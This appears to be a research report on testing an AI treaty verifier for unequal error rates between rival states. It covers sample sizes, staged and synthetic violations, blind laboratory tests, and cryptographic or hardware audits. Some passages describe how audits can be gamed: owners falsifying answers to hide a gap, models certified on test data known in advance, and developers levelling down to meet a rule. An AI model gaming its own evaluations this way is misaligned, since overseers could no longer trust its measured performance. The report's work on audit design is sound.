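The parties can run the same version of the verifier on test cases from each state and compare its output with answers they already know. To distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%, they need about 765 independent compliant cases per state. To distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%, they need only about 59 violations per state, but real violations are so rare that the parties would have to stage or simulate nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a treaty verifier. The closest existing practice is the blind testing of laboratories that analyze samples for chemical weapons.

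### Cases and correct answers

The parties have to agree on what counts as a test case, which could be one radar image of an air base or a month of images of that base. If a verifier receives 30 images a month and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, it will raise at least one false alarm in 26% of months. The parties also have to agree whether an alarm counts when the software raises it or only after an analyst confirms it. Recording both would be sensible, since the number of alarms raised determines how much work the analysts have, and the number confirmed determines how often a government faces an accusation.

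Both sides must also accept the ground truth. State B's word about its own bases isn't enough, because State A may believe that an alarm there was correct. Images from days when inspectors were at a base would be more convincing, and some older ones could come from the years of New START inspections. The parties will probably still disagree about a few cases. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 765 compliant cases produce about 8 false alarms, so ten disputed alarms could more than double the measured rate. The parties could report the rate with and without the disputed alarms.

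The miss rate depends on which violations are in the test. If the test set for State A shows launchers parked in the open and the set for State B shows launchers half hidden under nets, the verifier will miss more in State B for that reason alone. The parties can avoid this by using the same scenarios in the same proportions for both states.

### Dividing the cases

An overall rate can hide large differences between facilities, so the parties should sort the cases by facility type, season, sensor and sensor angle as well as by state. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from aircraft at four angles and in five kinds of scene. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on some of the angles and tested them on others. Networks trained at a single angle were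 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and to 26% when it was 45 degrees away. If the parties ignored the angle, they could therefore blame State B's terrain for errors caused by a satellite's orbit, which affects its viewing angle.

Finer divisions soon require many more cases. Four facility types, four seasons and two sensors make 32 groups per state, and 765 compliant cases in each group would total about 24,500 per state. Finer divisions also raise the risk of finding gaps by chance. If the parties compared the two states within each of 32 independent groups at the 5% level, they would have an 81% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none existed.

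*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) distinguishes tests that confirm a gap from exploratory ones, and considers confirmation most feasible for a few especially important groups. The parties could choose silos and launcher bases in advance as the groups to test, and treat any gap they find elsewhere as a lead that they would need to check on fresh cases. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a study of language-model audits, the researchers shuffled the errors at random so that any pattern they found would be false. With one setting, their search still reported a pattern in 22.6% of runs. Checking the patterns against cases they had set aside cut this to 8.4%.

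The parties can also use data from larger groups to improve error-rate estimates for small ones. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), a regression gave usable estimates even though 8 of 32 groups had fewer than ten observations. In a treaty test, such a regression could estimate the effect of winter from all facility types together and apply it to a type with few winter images. The estimate could be wrong if snow raises the verifier's error rate only at launcher bases. *SureMap* (2024) applies a related idea to clients who each test the same model on their own data. They can improve their estimates by exchanging only summary statistics, which might suit states that won't share images.

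### Fixing the threshold, the tolerated gap and the software

The parties should fix the alarm threshold before anyone sees the results, because a developer who can choose it afterwards can make a gap look small. In the score model for States A and B, a threshold of 2 gives false alarm rates of 2.3% and 6.7%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the difference to 0.5 points but increases the ratio of State B's rate to State A's from 2.9 to 4.6. At that threshold, the verifier also misses half of State A's violations and 69% of State B's. The parties therefore also have to agree in advance whether to limit the difference between the rates or their ratio.

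A large enough test would find some difference in error rates between almost any two states, so requiring a gap of exactly zero would be pointless. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead sets a tolerated gap in advance and offers different tests for two purposes. One is for proving that a gap exceeds the limit, and it keeps the risk of a wrong finding low. The other is for early warning, and it accepts more wrong findings in order to miss fewer real problems. In a treaty, the first would suit a formal complaint and the second would suit routine technical talks.

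A treaty test should specify the number format, supporting software and chips as well as the trained network, and the verifier should run on the same setup afterwards. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fixed models with different number formats and chips. In one task, they switched a language model to a compressed 8-bit format. The gap between the shares of men and women it selected fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which turned a fail into a pass under a limit of 5. By contrast, a smaller model made the same 204,204 decisions in strict 32-bit arithmetic on three different chips as in the 64-bit reference. At the fixed thresholds, every pass or fail that changed was already within sampling error of the limit. The compressed format could therefore change a close result, but the study does not show that it made the model fairer.

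### How many cases does a test need?

The usual formula for comparing two error rates p₁ and p₂ gives the number of independent cases per state as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For false alarm rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives

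7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

| Kind of error | State A | State B | Independent cases per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1% | 3% | about 765 |
| False alarms | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,830 |
| Misses | 10% | 30% | about 59 |
| Misses | 10% | 20% | about 196 |

A verifier that scans whole countries would be closer to the second row, where the same threefold gap takes ten times as many cases to detect. With 59 violations per state, as in the last row, the parties can detect only a very large gap in misses. *Measurement Under Selection* reports a similar limit. With small samples, its audit rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points.

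A perfect score in a small test is only weak evidence that a verifier's error rate is low. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which can be taken as the highest plausible error rate. A verifier that raises no false alarms in 100 compliant cases could therefore still have a false alarm rate of 3%, and one that catches all 59 test violations could still miss 5% of violations in use.

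### Many images of few sites

Satellites could photograph 765 compliant scenes in State B within days, but many of the images would show the same bases, where the verifier is likely to repeat its errors. With m images per site and a correlation of r between the verifier's errors on any two images of one site, the parties need

images = n × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 3%. Once the verifier has raised a false alarm at a site, the chance of another on a second image of that site is 32%. To tell 1% from 3%, the test would need:

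| Images per site | Images per state | Sites per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 765 | 765 |
| 5 | about 1,680 | 337 |
| 20 | about 5,100 | 256 |
| 100 | about 23,500 | 235 |

Taking more pictures of each site soon stops helping. At this correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of images of one site is equivalent to only about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent cases. A state with 40 launcher bases could supply the equivalent of at most 133 independent cases, enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of about 8%.

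This calculation assumes that the parties want to know how the verifier would perform at sites outside the test. If it will only watch those 40 bases, they can test it on all of them, and the correlation between images matters much less. The correlation becomes important again when the state builds a new base. The parties can also only guess the correlation until someone measures it, so a small pilot should come first.

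### Reporting the result

Suppose the verifier examines 765 independent cases in each state and raises 8 false alarms in State A and 23 in State B. The false alarm rates are 1.0% and 3.0%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. State B's rate is 2.9 times State A's, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 6.4. The rates almost certainly differ, but the gap could be small or large.

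If the parties had only checked whether the difference between the two averages exceeded the 1-point limit, State B would have proved its complaint. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that comparing single estimates with a fixed limit can flag small groups because of chance and miss real gaps in large ones. Tang and colleagues would certify a breach only if the lower bound on the gap were above the limit. A simple one-sided calculation puts that bound at about 0.8 points here, so State B has evidence of a gap but not of a breach. Proving that a true gap of 2 points exceeds the 1-point limit would take about 2,400 independent cases per state.

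To show that the verifier is acceptable, the upper bound on the gap in error rates has to be below the limit; failure to prove a breach is not enough. If both true error rates were 1%, showing this would take about 1,220 cases per state. The parties therefore have to decide whether State B must prove a breach or the developer must prove that the gap is tolerable. A small test favors the side without the burden of proof, so putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to pay for a larger test.

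### Stand-ins for real violations

In a staged exercise, a state openly does something that would otherwise break the treaty, such as bringing a thirteenth bomber to a base where it has declared twelve. The equipment, landscape and satellite images are all real. The American-Soviet experiment of 1988 involved only two explosions, but measuring a miss rate would take dozens of events. The host state also has a reason to make every violation conspicuous, because the verifier will then pass the test without the state revealing its subtler methods. The rival should therefore choose the scenarios from the agreed list, and the parties should draw the dates at random.

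Using retired equipment costs less and reveals less. A state could park old launchers at different sites for many satellite passes, although repeated images of the same few launchers would add little evidence. Old launchers may also differ from current ones, and the images would lack the crews and support vehicles that a verifier may have learned to use as signs of a launcher.

Placing the same object in both states' landscapes shows how much the surroundings affect the error rate. Shaya's test of civilian vehicles comes close to this. A network trained on vehicles photographed on sandstone and bare soil was 96.8% accurate on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% accurate on the same types of vehicle around factories, in urban areas and in woodland. Blacking out everything except a square around the vehicle raised this to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds had caused some of the errors.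 Clutter made some of the new scenes harder, but it was probably not the main cause of the drop, because a network trained on all five scenes reached 90.8%. That figure is somewhat inflated, since nearly identical views of a vehicle could appear in both training and testing.

Sending only State A's launcher to both countries would not show whether the verifier recognizes State B's launcher. A fuller design would put each state's launcher in each landscape. These miss rates are invented:

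| | State A's landscape | State B's landscape |
|---|---|---|
| State A's launcher | 10% | 15% |
| State B's launcher | 25% | 30% |

Here the landscape adds 5 percentage points to the error rate and the equipment adds 15, so the developers should look for more pictures of State B's launchers before looking for more of its deserts.

Simulated images are the cheapest substitute, and the only practical one for violations that no state would stage, such as building a secret reactor. But Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in their background, their graininess and the way objects scatter the radar signal. So a verifier may miss a simulated launcher that it would recognize in a real image, or the reverse.

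### Synthetic images for a verification exercise

In a 2023 project, Hoster and colleagues made synthetic satellite images of an imaginary nuclear power plant for a planned tabletop exercise. Participants would look for signs that a state was breaking an agreement.

The developers began with a video game engine, which arranged reactors, cooling towers and other buildings in different layouts on a grid. They could set the camera angle, time of day, cloud cover and level of activity, such as the number of cars in the parking lot. An image-generating model then made each plain rendering look more like a photograph, and a written prompt could change the season or surroundings. The model tended to lose small details such as cars and steam, so the developers pasted them back in. This method is useful for a treaty test because the developers know the correct answer for every image and can change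 one feature at a time.

The team identified three ways existing ideas about nuclear plants could bias the images. Their own knowledge of real plants shaped the layouts, a photograph of a real plant guided the style, and the words "nuclear power plant" in the prompt drew on the model's training pictures. They argued that these influences would limit variety but did not measure the effect. They did observe one bias when they gave the words "fall" or "winter" too much weight. The model then drew the background as if from near the ground, although the prompt asked for a satellite image. They attributed this to a shortage of satellite images in the training data.

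It is also hard to check whether synthetic images are good enough. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024) reports that four people shown images of ordinary land use took 33% to 57% of the synthetic ones for real, depending on the method, and 75% of the real ones. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues, 2024) compared human ratings of realism with a common automatic quality score for images of nuclear plants. The correlation was −0.91, so the methods that scored best tended to produce the images people found least realistic.

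Synthetic images can look real to people and still be a poor test, because the verifier may react to details that people ignore. A better check would be to make synthetic copies of compliant sites in both states and compare the verifier's false alarm rates on the copies with its rates on real photographs of the same sites. If the rates differ, the miss rates on synthetic violations aren't trustworthy. Agreement would be encouraging but would not prove that the synthetic violations are realistic.

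### Blind tests of chemical laboratories

The OPCW, which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends samples to designated laboratories that must keep passing blind tests. OPCW (2026) counted 29 of these laboratories in 24 countries. In each test, one laboratory adds undisclosed chemicals to samples, and another evaluates the participants' answers. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) give participants 15 days and require evidence from at least two analytical techniques. A laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses, but it fails the test if it reports a single false positive. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause before taking part again.

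Laboratories need at least two A grades and one B over three years to keep their status, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory that performs badly may be suspended and will no longer receive authentic samples.

In the latest test, reported by OPCW (2026), a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 identified all seven chemicals. These 12 included the American and Iranian laboratories and two each from Russia and China. No laboratory failed for a false positive, but three did in a test reported by OPCW (2022).

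States that distrust each other already accept a common test with known answers, prepared and marked in different countries, and the OPCW publishes the laboratories' results by name. An AI test would differ because treaty parties would give one verifier cases from many states, whereas the OPCW gives many laboratories the same samples. The parties also could not fail a verifier for a single false alarm, since it may make thousands of checks.

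The chemical tests are small, too. A laboratory that identifies seven out of seven chemicals could still have a true miss rate as high as 35%, assuming the seven results are independent. Repeating the test each year reduces this uncertainty, but only if the laboratory's methods stay much the same.

Laboratories also know when they are being tested. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Forensic Magazine that the team starts preparing its instruments as the date approaches. Analysts who review an AI verifier's alarms could also make a special effort during a test, even though the frozen software cannot. Treaty parties could prevent this by mixing test cases into the analysts' ordinary work. They should also make the test compulsory. According to OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), few laboratories analyzed an extra sample when the organization made it optional.

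### A biased model or a harder task?

The chemical tests also help to distinguish poor laboratory work from a difficult test. In OPCW (2025), 16 of the 23 regular participants that submitted reports on time missed the same chemical. The chemical was evidently hard to find, so missing it is not enough to show that any one of them did poor work. If only one laboratory had missed it, it would have been natural to suspect that laboratory's methods.

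The parties can apply the same reasoning to a verifier by giving its test images to expert analysts, who should not see its scores. Suppose that the verifier misses 18 of State B's 59 test violations and the analysts miss 6. Both miss the same 5, which are probably hard for anyone to detect. The analysts catch the other 13 that the verifier misses, while the verifier catches only 1 that the analysts miss. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about two of every thousand tests. The parties should make the same comparison in State A, because the verifier may be worse than analysts everywhere.

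Weighting the cases is another way to separate the causes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model can perform unequally when groups differ in ways that affect the task. They suggest reweighting the cases so that the groups become comparable. In this invented example, snow covers 20% of State A's compliant cases and 60% of State B's:

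| | False alarms without snow | False alarms with snow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |
| State B | 1% | 6% | 4.0% |
| State B, weighted to State A's share of snow | 1% | 6% | 2.0% |

If State B had the same share of snow as State A, the gap would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points come from worse performance on State B's snowy sites. The other 2 points could still reflect a flaw in the verifier's training. If the developers trained it on few snowy images from anywhere, it might do badly in snow only because snow is unfamiliar. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore separates familiar but harder cases from cases that were rare or absent in training. Its third category covers features that mean something different in the new setting, such as a crane that is routine at one state's silos but suspicious at another's.

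Analysts can also be unfamiliar with a country, so the parties should include analysts from both states and compare their errors. If both groups err more often on State B's images, those images are probably harder. If each group errs more often on the other state's images, the main problem is probably unfamiliarity, and more training examples from State B may help the verifier.

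## How can rivals run the test without giving away secrets?

Rivals can measure a difference in error rates without showing each other all their test images or the verifier's inner workings. But every known arrangement requires them to trust something, such as a third party, a piece of hardware or what a state says about its own bases. Cryptographic proofs now work for very large models and can replace trust in whoever runs the verifier, but they cannot show that a shelter State B described as empty was empty.

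### What the test would reveal

State B knows best what was at its bases on a given day, and it has reasons to misreport it. Suppose it supplies 765 cases that it calls compliant, but 15 are real violations. If the verifier flags 1% of the compliant cases and 90% of the violations, it raises about 21 alarms, and State B can claim a false alarm rate of 2.7% rather than 1%. State B could then demand a higher threshold for raising alarms, which would make the verifier miss more of its violations.

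The test material is also sensitive. Pictures from State A's satellites show how sharp the satellites' cameras are, and State B's records of what was in each shelter would help an enemy plan an attack. The verifier may reveal which of State B's weapons State A has managed to photograph.

Even the test results could help a violator. Suppose the verifier misses 16% of test violations overall, but 10% in clear weather and 60% in snow, which accounts for 12% of cases. In the earlier payoff example, a miss rate of up to about 28% still deterred cheating. A government that knew only the overall rate would therefore comply, but if it saw the breakdown, it could wait for snow and cheat then. Yet the parties need that breakdown to find out why the error rates differ.

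### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under any arms control agreement must reveal enough about a state's arming for its rival to detect cheating, but not so much that the rival gains too large a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

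In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a discount for delay, a deal without inspections is possible only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ the chance that the rival detects a round that fails, S the most the rival can offer for compliance, G the gain from success compared with being punished, and k the cost of trying. With λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, the deal holds if τ is at least one third. A verifier that detected half of the attempts would be good enough. If published test results taught the arming state to cut that chance to 30%, the deal would fail. The model allows for misses but not for false alarms, so it covers only part of what an error-rate test has to measure.

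Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

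Testing an AI verifier that uses satellite images involves the same trade-off, even though the verifier itself needs no inspectors, because someone has to establish what was in the pictures.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that solving one verification problem in an AI agreement can worsen another. Checks that provide more assurance also expose more secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more uncertainty. Better AI analysis detects more violations but also reveals more about things the agreement does not cover. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining uncertainty to demand further checks. Daley's example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but an error-rate test could start the same cycle. If the parties withheld the breakdown by season, opponents could ask what the parties were hiding.

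Technical improvement may not end such an argument. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What it can show | What it reveals | What the parties must still trust |
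|---|---|---|---|
| Each state tests a copy on its own secret data | A state's own error rates, to itself | The verifier, to both states | The other state's report |
| A third party holds both test sets | Error rates on comparable cases | Both sets of images, to the third party | The third party and the answers it receives |
| Both sides commit before the test | That nobody changed the verifier or the cases afterwards | Any cases the parties later open | The answers that nobody checks |
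| Jointly inspected hardware runs the test | Whether the gap is within the limit | Only the agreed output, if the machine works | The machine and the answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a hidden verifier meets the limit on fixed cases | Little beyond that statement | The answers, the choice of cases and the proof software |

### Testing at home

A state that tests a frozen copy of the verifier on its own secret data gets the most accurate estimate of its false alarm rate, because it has the best records. The estimate can help the state decide whether to sign the treaty, but it gives the rival almost no evidence, since the state can report whatever number it likes. Sharing the copy is also dangerous, because a government planning to cheat could use it to look for violations that the verifier misses.

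State A could instead keep the verifier and run State B's images itself, but it could then falsify the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates that changing two answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point. In the earlier example of 8 and 23 false alarms in 765 cases each, hiding eight of State B's 23 would bring the gap under a 1-point limit.

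Their remedy is to make the model's owner label many more cases than the test needs. The auditor uses an encrypted query to retrieve the answers the test needs, without the owner learning which ones they are. The owner would have to falsify far more answers to be confident of hiding the gap, which makes cheating easier to catch. But the owner still sees every image. State B could protect its secrets by padding the set with commercial satellite pictures, although State A might recognize which cases were real.

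### A third party

An international body could hold both test sets, apply the same labeling rules to each and report only the error rates. Blind tests of chemical laboratories are a partial precedent, but their samples contain no military secrets. A body that held images and site records from two nuclear-armed rivals would attract spies, and Iraq's fears show that a state may not trust inspectors to keep its secrets.

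The parties could reduce the damage from a leak by giving each state's cases to a different custodian. Each custodian would run the same frozen verifier and report only the counts. This would make it harder to ensure the two sets of cases were equally difficult, so the custodians would need to agree on scenarios and labeling rules beforehand.

### Committing before the test

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. A party publishes a short code computed from a file. The code reveals nothing about the file, but the party cannot later produce a different file that matches it. A test could use commitments as follows:

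1. The developer commits to the verifier, including its threshold and number format.
2. Each state commits to a large pool of test cases and their correct answers.
3. Both states contribute secret random numbers, which together determine the cases to use.
4. A custodian or sealed machine runs the verifier on those cases.
5. Inspectors check a random sample of the answers against other evidence.

The states have to commit to their test cases before they see the verifier, or they could choose cases they know it gets right or wrong. The developer has to commit to the verifier before seeing the cases for a similar reason. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on test data its developer knew in advance, yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography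 worked, but it certified only the result on that test set. Six of the nine published schemes the paper examines were at least partly vulnerable.

Their remedy is test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. They also warn against reusing test sets from which the developer has already learned a lot. A retrained treaty verifier may therefore need fresh cases, including dozens of newly staged violations.

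The random checks deter false answers. If State B has mislabeled 15 of its 765 cases and inspectors check 100 cases at random, they have an 88% chance of picking at least one mislabeled case. To recognize that the label is wrong, they need independent evidence of what was at the site. State B also has to show them 100 cases it might prefer to keep secret.

### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem because a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a simple precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside.

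Later projects tried to hide the measurement behind an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed answer. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one in the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning the warheads' design. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer would check it against agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Inspectors would see only a green or red light. The parties never put the system into use.

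The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, showed that a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons could design such a device together. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and a radioactive cobalt source took the place of a warhead.

Authenticating the device was harder than building it. The host must be sure that it does not record or transmit secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a green light. Whichever side supplies the device, the other has reason to suspect it. After the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take it away to examine it, because it may contain secret data.

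One response is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one of ten, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of using that one, and they can examine the other nine. This works only if they can recognize a rigged device when they open it.

A similar machine could hold the verifier and both states' test cases, then show a green light if the gap in error rates is within the limit. It would be much harder to authenticate than a radiation detector because it would need powerful chips and a large neural network. Fujimoto and Benz note that existing arms control instruments make physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI systems have no equivalent.

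Commercial chips with sealed areas for secret computation are a faster option. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, a study of audits for banks, note that these run at nearly normal speed but require trust in the manufacturer, and that researchers have broken the protections of some earlier ones. The examples they name come from Intel, Amazon and Microsoft. An American bank might accept these risks, but China would have good reason not to rely on American chips to guard pictures of its missile bases. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, wrote that researchers still had to develop tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy.

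### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it would show that the committed verifier's error rates on the committed cases differ between states by no more than an agreed amount.

Uddin and colleagues come closest to this. Using real mortgage applications, they proved the size of the gap between groups in a lending model's rate of positive decisions, and their result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full held-out data. In a treaty test, the same calculation would give the gap in false alarm rates if applied only to compliant cases, and the gap in miss rates if applied only to violations.

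Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, calculate an upper bound on the gap from the model's weights and summary statistics about each group, such as the average of each input feature, without running the model on individual cases. This saves a great deal of time. They estimate that an earlier scheme, which proved the output for each case, would need about four days for a network with only 62,000 parameters. But the shortcut suits lending data better than satellite images, where the average brightness of a pixel is a poor guide to whether a launcher is present. The parties would also need trustworthy statistics about violations, for which there is no equivalent of a national census.

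*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves a different property, that small changes to a particular input do not change the model's answer. This could show that a little haze in one image would not affect an alarm, but it would not establish an error rate.

A more general approach is to prove separately that the model produced each answer, then count the errors. Until recently this was too slow for large models. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated such proofs as needing research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.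 Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents another system and compares it with FlashProve.

| System | What it proves | Scale reached | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | Upper bound on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA, by Zhong and colleagues | Stable answer around one input | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| ZK-SR117, by Uddin and colleagues | Measured gap between groups | 32,768 loan records | 32 proofs, under 4 seconds each |
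| Sable, by Solberg | Exact output, weights not fully hidden | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | Output of a hidden model | 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second |

FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). This may be practical for a treaty test, which needs far fewer answers than daily monitoring. A test with 765 compliant cases and 59 violations from each of two states would have 1,648 cases. If each case filled FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), proving them all would take a little over four hours on one H100 chip. By default, a proof checks only one token of the reply, which would be enough if the verifier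 answered simply "alarm" or "no alarm". The estimate fits a verifier of short documents better than one of satellite images, which may need much more data per case.

These systems also affect which version of the verifier the parties can test. Sable proves the output of a model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. That model's preferred next token matched the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the parties would have to use the whole-number version for monitoring as well. Hidden weights also need lasting protection. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so as built it suits models that are already public.

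A valid proof still depends on the cases and answers that went into it. The software that produces and checks the proof could also contain mistakes. Computer-checked proofs show that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out. No outside test can rule out an asymmetry that a developer has deliberately hidden.

### Publishing only the gap

The parties could also limit what a violator can learn from the result. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), each query contains one case from every group, and the auditor receives only comparisons between the groups. A treaty test could use pairs of violations, one from each state, and report only the pairs in which the verifier caught one violation and missed the other.

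Suppose that in 100 pairs the verifier catches only State A's violation 25 times and only State B's 5 times. State B's miss rate is 20 points higher than State A's. The parties do not learn how often the verifier missed both violations, so State B's rate could be anywhere from 25% to 95%. But State B now knows the rate is at least 25%, so a large gap reveals a weakness even when the parties withhold the rates.

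A pass-or-fail result reveals less than the exact gap in error rates, provided that nobody can keep asking with different limits. If the gap is between 0 and 32 points, five yes-or-no answers are enough to narrow it to a one-point range. The treaty should therefore fix the limit and the number of questions in advance.

False alarm rates need less protection because they do not directly show which violations the verifier misses. A violator might still use them to pick a place where analysts are accustomed to dismissing alarms. But the parties could reasonably publish false alarm rates by season and facility type while reporting only whether the gap in miss rates is within the limit.

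## What can be done once a gap is found?

The quickest remedy is to give each state its own alarm threshold, but this only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better training data can reduce both, although training methods that favor the worst-served group have had mixed results on satellite images. If a state's forces are out of sight, the state has to make them easier to see. Some gap will usually remain, so the parties also need rules for handling disputed alarms.

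| Remedy | What it can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Equalize one error rate at once | The other error rate gets worse |
| Better data and training | Reduce both error rates | Time, and images that a state may want to keep secret |
| Cooperative measures | Expose violations that no software could detect | The monitored state reveals more of its forces |
| A second verifier | Offset one side's bias with the other's | More disputed cases to settle |

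### Separate thresholds

In the score model, raising State B's threshold from 2 to 2.5 cuts its false alarm rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, the same as State A's, but raises its miss rate from 30.9% to 50%. In 10,000 checks with 10 real violations, State B would face about 440 fewer false alarms, and the verifier would catch 5 violations instead of about 7.

To equalize both error rates without improving the model, the parties would have to cut the detection probability in State A from 84% to 50%. Raising State A's threshold enough to do this would also reduce its false alarm rate to about 0.1%, so the two states' false alarm rates would still differ. Hardt and colleagues note that equalizing both rates can require randomized thresholds. The operators could raise State A's threshold to about 3.03 and then flag about 2% of its checks at random. About 215 of State A's 227 false alarms would come from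 this random flagging, and State B would gain nothing.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "leveling down" for closing a gap by making results worse for some groups. They explain that developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule. Changing the decisions a model is least confident about reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these decisions. The most accurate way to equalize results is therefore to improve them partway for the worse-served group and worsen them for the better-served one. Standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits did this. The paper also cites image recognition research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate in every group.

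As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that can impose such a standard, for example a detection rate of at least 70%. The maximum error rates suggested earlier for deterrence work in the same way. To bring State B's miss rate below 25%, the operators could lower its threshold to 1.82 without changing State A's. This would raise State B's false alarm rate to 9.3%.

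That increase is harder to justify in a treaty than in cancer screening, the paper's main example. A patient who puts up with more false positives may also benefit from having a cancer found in time. Under a treaty, State B faces the extra false alarms, while the extra detection benefits its rival. State B could reasonably ask its rival to pay for reviewing the extra alarms or to make some other concession.

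The wording of a minimum standard also matters. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that minimum standards can still lead to leveling down if they only compare groups. For example, a treaty might require the verifier to meet its error limits at the same share of bases in each state. The developers could comply by making the verifier fail at more of State A's bases.

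A legal settlement over discrimination in Meta's advertising had a similar flaw. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system Meta built to comply improved the measures in the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer of the opportunity ads that the settlement covered. The settlement did not rule this out. Similarly, if a secret treaty test passes a verifier whenever the gap in error rates is small, a verifier with high error rates for every state could pass. The test should also confirm that each state's error rates are below a fixed limit.

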